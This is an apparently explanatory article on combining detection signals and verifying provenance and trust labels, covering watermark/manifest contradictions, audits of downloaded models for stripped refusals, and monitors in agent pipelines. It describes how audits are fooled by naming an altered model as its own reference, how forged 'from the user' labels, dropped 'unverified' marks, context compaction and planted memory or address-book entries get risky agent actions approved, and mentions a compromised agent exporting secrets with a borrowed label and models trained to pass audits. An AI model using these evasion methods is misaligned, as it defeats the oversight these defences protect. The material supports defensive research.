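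Veto power is practical only if the signal rarely fires on good cases. Wild and colleagues also tried rejecting anyone flagged by at least one spoof detector. The error rate was about 22%, because false rejections add up across detectors, just as false alarms do over repeated checks.

A revoked signing certificate is a better candidate for a veto. If some signal caught 90% of bad uploads and fired on only one good upload in 100,000, an upload it flagged would have about a 99% chance of being bad, even if the monitor's other signal did not fire. Letting one signal approve an upload on its own is much more dangerous than letting one block it, because if a valid signature is enough to skip the classifier, an adversary only has to obtain a signature.

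### A signed record that contradicts a watermark

The rules so far combine results regardless of what each signal indicates. With signed media, two positive results can contradict each other. An image may carry both a signed C2PA record, called a manifest, and an invisible watermark from the AI system that generated it. Each has its own checking procedure, which doesn't use the other's result.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, sorted the possible results into four states.

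| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid manifest** | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI generation, contradictory if it doesn't | The manifest is the only evidence |
| **No valid manifest** | The watermark is the only evidence | No evidence either way |

The researchers produced the contradiction without breaking any cryptography. They generated 500 images, watermarked them and signed each with a manifest that described only an edit in a photo program. They left out the field that discloses AI generation, an omission the C2PA standard allows. The public Content Credentials Verify website displayed an example image as human-edited. The researchers had signed with their own certificate, so the site warned that it didn't recognize the issuer, but it gave no other warning.

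The joint audit checks both signals and applies the table. If the manifest is valid and the watermark is present, it also looks for the disclosure. The audit correctly classified all 3,500 test images, made up of the same 500 images in seven conditions: unmarked, watermarked without a manifest, honestly signed, misleadingly signed, and misleadingly signed after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

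The perfect score mostly reflects how easy this watermark is to read. It hides 256 bits, and the detector needs to recover 75% of them. Guessing gets about half right, and the detector recovered 90% even from the worst of the altered images. Nemecek and colleagues tested only one watermark and one image generator, and nobody tried to remove the watermark. Removing it would leave the manifest as the only evidence, which is the same state a genuine signed photograph is in. The tests included no images in that state, so they don't show how often the audit would wrongly accuse a real photograph.

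A contradiction shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete, but not that anyone lied. An artist could produce one innocently by touching up an AI image in a program that doesn't check for watermarks. An adversary might copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. The platform should therefore send images with contradictory records to a person instead of automatically labeling them as fakes.

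### Which results to show the public

In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues considered a manifest, a watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, and a perceptual hash. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results and judged that 20 justify high confidence.

All 20 depend on an exact match between the file and a signed manifest. In 16, the manifest is attached to the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. A matching perceptual hash is never enough by itself, because different images can share a hash and small edits that change an image's meaning may not change its hash.

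"High confidence" here applies only to what a valid signature establishes. Young and colleagues extend it to the truth of the signer's claims only when a trusted service both generated and signed the file online.

They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving the weaker ones to forensic investigators. In one of their examples of how a weak result can mislead, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the tool adds its watermark. A website that reads only the watermark might then label the photograph AI-generated. If it recovers the full manifest, it can show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so visitors can judge whether the edit matters.

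This advice leaves a gap because the recommended procedure stops as soon as it finds a valid, matching manifest, without checking the watermark. A misleading manifest like those of Nemecek and colleagues would count as a high-confidence result if its signer had a trusted certificate. A verification tool could keep the strict standard for what it displays but always read the watermark as well. If the watermark contradicted the manifest, the tool could withhold the result while someone investigates.

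Platforms also have to handle missing signals. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack any provenance until more cameras and programs support it, so a platform that flagged every file without a manifest would mostly flag legitimate ones. But if platforms ignore missing signals, an adversary can remove any signal that would reveal the attack. In Ootani's tests, removing the raw GPS readings lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.50. A missing signal should count as suspicious to the extent that legitimate cases normally have it. For example, a photograph from a newsroom that signs everything should be checked more closely if it has no signature.

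### When to block and when to ask a person

The upload monitor can block an upload, accept it or send it to a reviewer, and the best choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an upload is bad. On average, accepting it costs p times the harm of a missed bad upload, and blocking it costs 1 − p times the harm of a wrongful block. Suppose those harms are $200 and $50, and that a review costs $5 and always gives the right answer.

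| Result | Uploads a day | Chance bad | Cost of accepting | Cost of blocking | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal fires | 9,704 | 0.01% | $0.02 | $50 | $5 |
| One fires | 214 | 8.4% | $17 | $46 | $5 |
| Both fire | 82 | 98.8% | $198 | $0.60 | $5 |

The cheapest policy is to accept an upload when neither signal fires, block it when both do, and review it when they disagree. Reviewing 214 uploads a day costs $1,070 and finds 18 bad ones, or about $59 for each bad upload found. At three minutes per upload, the reviews take nearly 11 hours a day.

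If an adversary suppresses one signal, no bad upload triggers both, so the monitor blocks none automatically. But it now sends 90 bad uploads to review, along with 196 good ones. The platform catches as many bad uploads as it would under the "either" rule, without wrongly blocking those good ones. If uploads suddenly stop triggering both signals, that is also a useful warning that someone may have learned to spoof one of them.

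When nobody can review a case in time, as when an AI agent is about to delete a database or a bank is about to release a transfer, the only choices are to block or accept it. With 18 bad cases and 196 good ones among the disagreements, blocking is worthwhile only if a missed bad case does at least 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That is probably true for an irreversible action that the user can retry later if it is blocked, but it may not be for a news video that loses its value within hours. If a platform expects an adversary to silence one signal, the threshold falls to about two times, so the platform should block much more readily.

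Reviewers may be inclined to approve everything, because eleven of every twelve cases in the normal queue are good. They also need evidence that the monitor didn't have, such as the original camera file or a call to the person who supposedly filmed the clip. With only the same two scores, they can't do much better than the rule that produced the disagreement.

An adversary can also attack the review queue. Someone who uploads 1,000 harmless clips that trigger one signal raises the day's reviews from 214 to 1,214, and the bad uploads wait among them. Limiting how many disputed uploads one account can submit makes this somewhat harder. The platform should also decide in advance what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If unreviewed uploads go live after a set time, an adversary can flood the queue to get bad uploads published even though one signal flagged them.

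## A worked case: auditing a downloaded model with two signals

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help writing malware. Anyone who can download a model's weights (its learned parameters) can also edit them, and some people remove the refusals and upload the result. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 models with modified safety training on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

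Before hosting a model, a platform may want to know whether someone has removed the model's refusals. An audit published in July 2026 uses two signals to check for this. Both compare the uploaded model (the candidate) with the model it supposedly derives from (the reference). The audit did well when the reference was genuine but failed completely when it wasn't.

### How much of the refusal gap is left

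A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In a model that refuses harmful requests, the activations after a harmful request differ from those after a harmless one. Messenger measures this difference with pairs of questions, such as one about building a bomb at home and one about building a birdhouse. The July audit uses 500 such pairs. Each harmless request has a similar topic and the same leading verb as its harmful partner, so the difference in activations should mostly reflect refusal.

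The audit first runs all the pairs through the reference. At each layer ℓ, it subtracts the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then scales the result to length 1. This gives a refusal direction, r. It then measures how far the activations a of any model M extend along r:

$$\text{gap}(M) = \underset{\ell}{\text{mean}}\Bigl[\underset{\text{harmful}}{\text{mean}}(a_\ell \cdot r_\ell) - \underset{\text{harmless}}{\text{mean}}(a_\ell \cdot r_\ell)\Bigr], \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{gap}(\text{candidate})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}$$

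The outer average covers roughly the middle third of the layers. Suppose that in the reference, harmful requests average 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 2, a gap of 8. If the candidate's averages are 3 and 2, its gap is 1 and ρ is 1/8, or 0.125. A ρ near 1 means the gap is intact, and a ρ near 0 means it is mostly gone.

Flagging every candidate with ρ below 0.5 caught 63% of altered models and wrongly flagged 14% of harmlessly edited ones. The audit missed so many altered models because a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still distinguishing them internally from harmless ones. Messenger found a public fine-tune (a model someone has trained further) that complied with nearly all 20 harmful test prompts. The fine-tune's activations for harmful and harmless requests were still 5.45 standard deviations apart, well above Messenger's passing mark of 3.5,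 and measuring at any other layer didn't expose it either.

### How concentrated the weight change is

The other signal ignores activations and looks at the weights. For a given weight matrix, let ΔW be the reference's version minus the candidate's. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction, and its singular value σ gives its size. The audit calculates the largest piece's share of the total:

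$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, E₁ is 9/11, or 0.82. If all three are equal, it is 0.33. The audit averages E₁ over two matrices in each of the middle layers.

A targeted edit that removes refusals tends to change the weights mostly along one direction, which pushes E₁ toward 1. Ordinary training usually spreads the change over more directions. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) showed that the largest pieces of a weight change often correspond to behavior the model learned in fine-tuning. The paper uses those pieces to detect prompts containing secret triggers that switch off a model's refusals.

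Flagging every candidate with E₁ of at least 0.5 caught 90% of altered models but wrongly flagged 22% of harmless edits. E₁ measures how concentrated a change is, not what the change does. One check used an altered model that refused only 12% of harmful requests and was then retrained to refuse all of them. The retrained model's E₁ was still 1.0, so E₁ alone would have flagged a model whose owner had made it safer.

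E₁ may also miss harmful behavior that a model learns through ordinary training. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and tested several ways of detecting this from the weights. A score adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan's method had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.66, not much better than chance. That score used different matrices from E₁, so the result is only suggestive. Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, compares the weight change with changes from models whose training is known, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00. But on models with secret triggers, TRACE's AUROC was 0.23 before the researchers gave it examples of that kind of change and 0.72 afterwards.

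### The standardized sum

The audit can't simply add ρ and E₁, because they have different spreads and a low ρ is suspicious while a high E₁ is. It therefore reverses the sign of ρ and standardizes both signals. Standardizing means subtracting the average over a comparison group of models and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score:

$$s = z(-\rho) + z(E_1), \qquad z(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

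The table uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that ρ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, that E₁ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the audit flags any sum above 0.

| Invented model | ρ | E₁ | z(−ρ) | z(E₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed by a targeted edit | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 2.45 |
| Refusals removed, gap mostly intact | 0.8 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
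| Refusals removed by broader retraining | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmless merge of two models | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.75 |

The sum classifies all five correctly. The rule ρ < 0.5 would miss the model whose gap is mostly intact. The rule E₁ ≥ 0.5 would miss the broadly retrained model and wrongly flag the merge.

Like Ootani's weighted sum, the standardized sum can let one signal mask the other. The same model's score also changes if the comparison group's averages change. The researcher tried a version without a comparison group, but it did worse on unfamiliar model families. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive rate and the share of good cases accepted) was 0.82 instead of 0.89.

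### Results on 94 models

The researcher started from a registry of 273 public models in four groups: Qwen, Qwen versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models, Llama and Gemma. Of these, 71 had both an audit result and a label from a guard model, a separate language model that judged whether their answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. The researcher excluded 14 that were described as altered but still refused, which left 57 altered models. The other 37 were harmless edits: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges (which combine the weights of several models) and two instruction-tuned models.

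The computing power of one workstation limited the sample size, and the researcher reports that nobody selected models by their results. But leaving out the 14 ambiguous models probably made the two groups easier to separate. A platform would still have to decide how to handle such models.

| Score | AUROC | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activation gap alone | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
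| Weight change alone | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Standardized sum | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation based on the AUROC and the number of models in each group. They overlap, but all three scores cover the same models, and the researcher found the sum significantly better than either signal alone. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because models from the same family, or altered by the same method, aren't fully independent.

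The correlation between ρ and E₁ was −0.41. Because a low ρ and a high E₁ are both suspicious, the negative correlation means that the signals tend to agree. Two useful signals have to agree to some extent because they track the same thing. If the scores followed bell curves and the signals' errors were unrelated within each group, AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.90 would produce a correlation of about −0.4 and a combined AUROC of about 0.94. The reported values are close to both, which is decent evidence that the signals' errors were mostly unrelated on these models.

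To see whether a threshold would carry over to new kinds of model, the researcher set it using all but one model family, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family. Balanced accuracy was 0.89 and the false-positive rate was 11%, which together imply that the audit caught about 89% of altered models. The researcher also reports that it missed 4 of 57, a catch rate of 93%. The difference may come from how the results were averaged across families.

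The 11% false-positive rate comes from only 37 harmless edits, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 25%. At the threshold set on the full sample, the audit wrongly flagged three of the 26 fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. Merges may be harder to audit, but two errors are too few to tell. The sample had no quantized models, which store weights less precisely to save memory, so the false-positive rate for them is unknown, even though platforms host many of them.

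Altered models made up 61% of the sample. If they made up 1% of a platform's uploads, as in the video example, then at the held-out rates only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The researcher recommends the audit only for deciding which models a person should examine, which seems right given these numbers.

The labels come from a behavioral test that a platform could run itself. An internal audit is faster, and a model could be trained to pass the behavioral test by refusing well-known prompts while complying with others. Messenger's activation scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a large behavioral benchmark. Messenger still recommends a behavioral test for every model that passes the scan, because of cases like the fine-tune that the scan missed.

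### When the uploader chooses the reference

All of these results assume a genuine reference. On Hugging Face, information about the reference comes from the uploader, who can name a base model in a metadata field that the site displays on the model's page (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*). Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that this field is optional and unverified, and cite a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parentage.

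Suppose someone removes a model's refusals, uploads the result and names an identical copy as its base. The audit takes its refusal direction from that copy and finds the same gap in both models, so ρ is exactly 1. The weights are also the same, so ΔW is zero and E₁ is 0/0, which the audit treats as no change. If E₁ counts as 0, the model's sum in the illustration above is −3, which looks less suspicious than the harmless fine-tune's. The uploader doesn't need to train anything or know the threshold.

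Rejecting exact copies wouldn't solve this problem. Both signals measure what changed between the reference and the candidate, so neither can detect a change that was already in the reference. If a fifth of the people uploading altered models also named an altered reference, the audit's miss rate would rise from 7% to about 26%, while its AUROC on unaltered references stayed at 0.95.

An owner with full access to a model could also train it to pass the audit while still complying with harmful requests. That takes more skill and computing power than naming a false reference, and establishing the true reference wouldn't prevent it.

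### Establishing the reference first

A root of trust is the key, device or party that must be trustworthy for the remaining checks to be valid. Here it is whoever supplies the reference. The activation gap and the weight change use different data and made mostly unrelated errors in the tests, but both depend on the same reference, so using both doesn't protect against a false one. A third signal that used the same reference, such as TRACE's measure of weight change from a trusted base model, wouldn't help either.

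The audit can be done without a base model for reference, but it is less accurate. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to a model's weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and barely beat chance on others. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites this dependence on the base model as one reason to verify a model's ancestry independently.

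The researcher behind the July audit recommends accepting only references whose origin the platform can verify, for example through a hash signed by the original publisher. Having weights similar to the official model's isn't enough to prove a reference's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test, but it mistook one lightly fine-tuned model for a copy of its parent stored in a different number format. An uploader's reference with a small, harmful edit might likewise look like a harmless copy of the official model.

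An authentic reference can still be unsuitable. Messenger tested an official instruction-tuned release, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, that complied with 95% of harmful prompts and showed little separation between harmful and harmless requests, so ρ would be weak evidence of whether anyone had altered a model derived from it. The platform should therefore run a refusal audit on the reference too, a step Messenger suggests but hasn't tested.

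A bad reference is easy to overlook because it may not cause unusual alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports this problem in a monitor that learns from a chip's electric current what permitted work looks like, then flags anything different. With clean recordings, the monitor caught every test window of one kind of hidden AI training. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold reduced detection to zero, and the monitor raised fewer alarms on permitted work. Kimpson recommends controlling how the reference is recorded and regularly testing the monitor on known bad cases that closely resemble permitted ones.

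A platform could test a model audit in the same way by running a known altered model from the same family against the proposed reference. If the reference is sound, ρ should usually be low. If ρ is close to 1, either the reference has also lost its refusals or the audit can't detect that kind of alteration. In either case, the platform shouldn't rely on a pass. When no verified reference exists, the platform should record the model as "not audited" and test its behavior directly.

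## Checking where a trust label came from before acting on it

The model audit failed when an uploader named an altered model as the reference, because the platform relied on a field that the uploader controlled. Trust labels, which are tags such as "trusted", "unverified" or "approved by the user" on a message, claim or file, can cause the same problem. A monitor should not let a trust label make a decision more permissive until it has checked where the label came from. This rule can be called "verify-before-trust", though that is not an established term.

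The rule deliberately covers only labels that claim something is trusted. A monitor can usually act on an "untrusted" label without checking it, because the worst result is a needless refusal or review. If adversaries start using false warnings to block other people's messages, the operator will have to check the warnings too.

A label written inside a message is a claim by the message's author. Suppose 95% of honest messages and 5% of malicious ones include the words "approved by finance". Seeing the words then multiplies the odds that a message is honest by 19. If attackers start adding the words to all of their messages, the factor drops to 0.95, and the words no longer help identify honest messages. A label becomes evidence when a separate party assigns it and binds it to the content, for example by signing the label together with a hash of the message.

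### When "unverified" disappears

In many agent systems, one model proposes an action, another summarizes the discussion, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a monitor reads only the shortened version. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when the summaries keep a claim of authorization but drop the warning that nobody verified it.

Hu wrote 16 harmless actions and 40 that would be acceptable with real authorization but risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Eleven monitors judged each action under four conditions. In one, the accompanying note contained no claim about authorization. In the other three, it contained a claim that the action was authorized, which was marked as unverified, left unmarked or marked as verified. The table shows average approval of the risky actions.

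| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
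| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

When claims lacked the "unverified" mark, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. For every monitor, approval rates with unmarked and verified claims differed by less than six percentage points.

Keeping the "unverified" mark on a claim wouldn't have helped every monitor. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim and 99% when it made a claim marked as unverified. Only five monitors responded clearly to the mark: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Even these may have treated it as a general warning, since it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's approval of harmless actions from 70% to 40%.

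The unmarked note also left out the words attributing the claim to a planning agent, so the comparison changed two things. Hu also tested a note with an attribution but no "unverified" mark. Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions, but Llama's approval fell to 19%, so the attribution alone accounted for much of the drop on Llama. The open-weight monitors in this experiment were all small, and frontier models may behave differently.

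Unsupported claims also raised approval on two public test sets. Adding a claim that a supervisor had reported the action as authorized raised the average approval rate across nine monitors from 16% to 30% for harmful requests in WildGuard, and from 53% to 74% for unsafe tool use in ATBench.

### Lost in ordinary summaries

A warning that an authorization is unverified can disappear without any adversary. Hu had two stronger models judge whether 60 summaries and 250 memory notes still showed that the authorization was unverified. The warning was completely lost in 10% to 13% of the summaries, mostly those written by the smallest model, and in 36% to 90% of the memory notes, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B never dropped the warning completely from its 12 summaries but did from 90% of its memory notes, so a model that passes a test on one task can still fail on the other.

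Hu then connected a summarizer, a memory compressor and a monitor. While the mark was visible, the three monitors tested approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions, but it also made them refuse 47% to 100% of the harmless requests. After the text had passed through the summarizer and the compressor, they approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions and every harmless request.

A better summarizer helped only a little. It kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval on the two monitors tested fell by ten points, to 43% and 48%. The summaries often presented the authorization as the main fact and moved the warning to the end. Adding a tag to the end of notes that had lost the warning lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but approval was still between 41% and 69%.

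Telling monitors to be stricter had mixed results. Hu instructed six monitors to count an action as authorized only if someone had verified the authorization. Losing the "verified" mark then had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it had a larger effect than before on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B approved harmless requests much less often, even when their authorization was marked as verified.

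### A summary in the user's place

When a long conversation nears a model's length limit, an agent's harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects tools that read the user's request and write a policy listing what the agent may do. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, which is where these tools look for the request.

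In one test, the user had named the right payee, but an attacker had planted a notice that listed a different account as plain data. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any check that reads only text. Let p_L be the chance that the check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

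$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the text the check reads for legitimate records and the text it reads for forged ones. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, a check that accepts 90% of legitimate records must also accept at least 70% of forged ones. If an attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly, the distance is 0 and no prompt or detector can separate the two.

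Planted commands are easier to catch than planted data because legitimate records rarely contain commands. Frontier models usually flagged the commands in their summaries but rarely flagged an account number presented as data. Among summaries that kept the attacker's account number, the policy named that account in 3% of cases when the summary flagged it as suspicious and in 65% when it didn't.

The researchers give the agent the summary and the policy writer the user's actual messages. The harness tags each message on arrival with a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. It later checks the tags, the order and the number of messages, because an attacker might otherwise replay an old request or leave out a later cancellation. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs with this defense, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

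### Forged and borrowed labels

An adversary can also add a false label. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) attacked three agent programs through messages from another agent, with each program running five models. Some runs included a strong label warning that such messages are untrusted. Han measured the breach rate, the share of attacks that the model failed to refuse, including attacks that another safeguard later stopped.

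On Claude Code, the warning reduced the breach rate from 74% to 13%. When the attacker falsely claimed in the message that it came directly from the user, the rate rose to 52%, about the same as with a much weaker label. The same forgery raised the rate from 34% to 52% on a second program, while on a third the rate went from 28% to 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. Han notes that a claim about a message's source is part of the message's content and can't prove where it came from.

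A signature prevents this kind of forgery, but an adversary may still attach a genuine label to the wrong item. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) had a compromised agent take a validly signed "trusted" label from a harmless configuration file and present it when trying to export secrets. A check of the signature alone allowed the export. Unlike Nikon's camera, which signed an image it should have rejected, the issuer here had labeled the right item, and the agent moved the label.

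The platform blocked the export when it used its own record of the data that had entered the agent's context. The record and the signature each stopped an attack that the other missed.

| Protection | Genuine label from another item | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Allowed | Blocked |
| Platform's own record only | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

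The testbed was small, and the record covered only messages that passed through the platform. If one agent had paraphrased a hidden instruction to another through some other channel, the platform wouldn't have recorded it.

### A planted entry in the history

A monitor that keeps its own record can still misjudge where an entry came from. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied formal rules to recorded agent runs. One rule flagged bank transfers to anyone who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data, and a similar rule flagged emails to unknown recipients. Compared with a rule that flagged every financial action, the transfer rule reduced flags on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%.

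The researchers then planted one line in the text each agent had read, formatted like an entry in the account data or address book. This reversed 94% of 403 payment flags and 99% of 203 email flags. Naming the attacker's account or address in ordinary prose reversed no flags, because the monitor identified known payees and contacts by the format of the entry.

The solution was to trust a name or account only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. No planted line then reversed a flag, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. The email rule already trusted only tool results, but this was not enough because planted text can arrive inside them.

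On runs without planted text, the two versions gave identical results, so ordinary testing couldn't have shown which one was safe. The researchers tested only planted-text attacks, and an adversary who compromised the lookup tool could still supply a false answer.

### Levels that a writer can lower but not raise

Trust labels in an agent's long-term memory need to remain reliable for weeks. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests a memory system that gives each entry a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. The user's messages get a higher level than web pages, tool results or notes from other agents. A writer can give an entry a lower level than the writer's own, but never a higher one.

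A writer could get around this rule if summarizing an untrusted page produced a trusted note. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, prevent this by giving a derived note the lowest level among its sources:

$$\text{level}(\text{note}) = \min_i\, \text{level}(\text{source}_i)$$

Suppose an agent summarizes a user's instructions together with an invoice from a website. The summary gets the invoice's lower trust level. Weeks later, the agent can still read the bank account details in the summary, but it needs the user's approval to send money to that account. The idea goes back to a 1977 integrity policy by Kenneth Biba. ClawMMU's researchers have not yet implemented the design.

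Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, fixes a memory entry's authority when the entry is first written, so a trusted tool that repeats untrusted text can't raise that authority. The underlying reason, given in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), is that passing a claim through a tool doesn't by itself make the claim better justified.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the level has to be stored outside the note. On one benchmark, the models tested rewrote 96% to 100% of planted observations as if they were the user's history or an established workflow. In a separate set of synthetic cases, memories written by one of these models led to an unauthorized action 93% of the time. A gate that used only the platform's records of source and confirmation stopped every such action. It ignored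 the words "user-confirmed" in the text and treated missing records as unconfirmed. The result depends on the platform labeling the source and the action's risk correctly.

Under these rules, trust levels can only fall, and one web page can lower the level of many later notes, so the system needs a controlled way to raise them. In Yocam and colleagues' test, the default rule blocked a legitimate payment because the invoice number came from an image. A logged approval of that one number let the payment proceed while the attack stayed blocked. The test had only three legitimate tasks, too few to show how often users would have to give such approvals. If they have to do it constantly, many will probably stop reading the requests.

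### Six checks in order

SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying software packages, gives a sequence of checks that also works for other labels. Suppose a payment agent receives a request, labeled "approved by finance", to send a supplier $4,800. The first four checks below follow SLSA's sequence, and the last two address the losses Hu measured.

1. Check the signature. The monitor should use a key it obtained in advance, not one that came with the request. Without a valid signature, the label is only a claim.
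2. Match the label to the exact object. The monitor recomputes a hash of the payee, amount and invoice number and compares it with the signed hash. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) does this for permissions passed between agents, and also checks that each permission is recent and unused. Otherwise an attacker could reuse an old approval to pay the same invoice twice.
3. Check the issuer. SLSA recommends that a verifier keep its own list of trusted builders and the highest level it accepts from each. If a builder claims Level 3 but the list allows Level 2, the package gets Level 2. Similarly, the finance department's key may be good enough for a payment but not for a password reset.
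4. Compare the label with stated expectations. For a package, these include the source repository and the build settings. For the payment, they might be the supplier's account on file and the amount on the purchase order. SLSA recommends rejecting any unrecognized build parameter, and the payment monitor should likewise reject an unexpected field, such as one that overrides the account on file.
5. Carry the status as structured data. The monitor should record the result, the issuer and the object's hash where no model can rewrite them, and later monitors should read that record directly.
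6. Treat a missing status as unverified. This should apply whether the status was lost, has expired or never existed.

For the fifth check, a structured field inside the text isn't enough. Hu put the "unverified" status in a field in JSON, a standard data format, and passed it through two summarizers. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% when it was in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 10% of cases when it was in the field and 100% when it was in prose.

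The fourth check relies on the expectations being correct, so an adversary must not be able to change them. SLSA describes three ways to set them. A verifier can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert if later ones differ, which works only if the first was sound. The producer can state the expectations over an authenticated channel, perhaps with two people approving each change. A third option is to permanently tie the package's name to a source repository that defines the other settings.

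An operator can test all six by taking a genuine approval and breaking one thing at a time. The monitor should refuse to act if the signature is missing, the amount has changed, the label belongs to another invoice, or the issuer lacks authority. The operator should then send an unverified request through every summarizer and memory store in the system and check that it is still labeled unverified when it reaches the last monitor.

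### A genuine label on false content

These checks establish who issued a label and for which object, but not whether the content is true or safe, as the malicious TanStack packages showed. According to SLSA, even its Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the build platform. Fei and colleagues' remedy has a similar limit, because it treats anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words, even if an attacker wrote it.

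Content with an untrusted label can still be true. Karunanidhi's first experiment added 360 plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of all entries, and the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A content filter that had caught 83% of planted instructions in another test rejected none of these statements, because nothing in the text showed that they were false.

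The memory system also used trust levels to rank what it retrieved. Apart from some smaller terms, an entry's score was a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and its trust value, which was 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted entries. With weights w_s for similarity and w_t for trust, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

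$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

The system's original weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, which put this threshold at 0.175. The false statements resembled the questions so closely that their similarity advantage was about 0.32, and accuracy recovered only to 32%. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.54 and accuracy to 48%.

Karunanidhi then removed the false statements and marked the correct evidence as coming through an untrusted channel. With the new weights, the system retrieved none of that evidence on all 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%, compared with 86% when the ranking ignored trust. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted channels, which would leave room for good evidence, but has not built or tested this.

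## Verifying the labels used to train and tune the monitor

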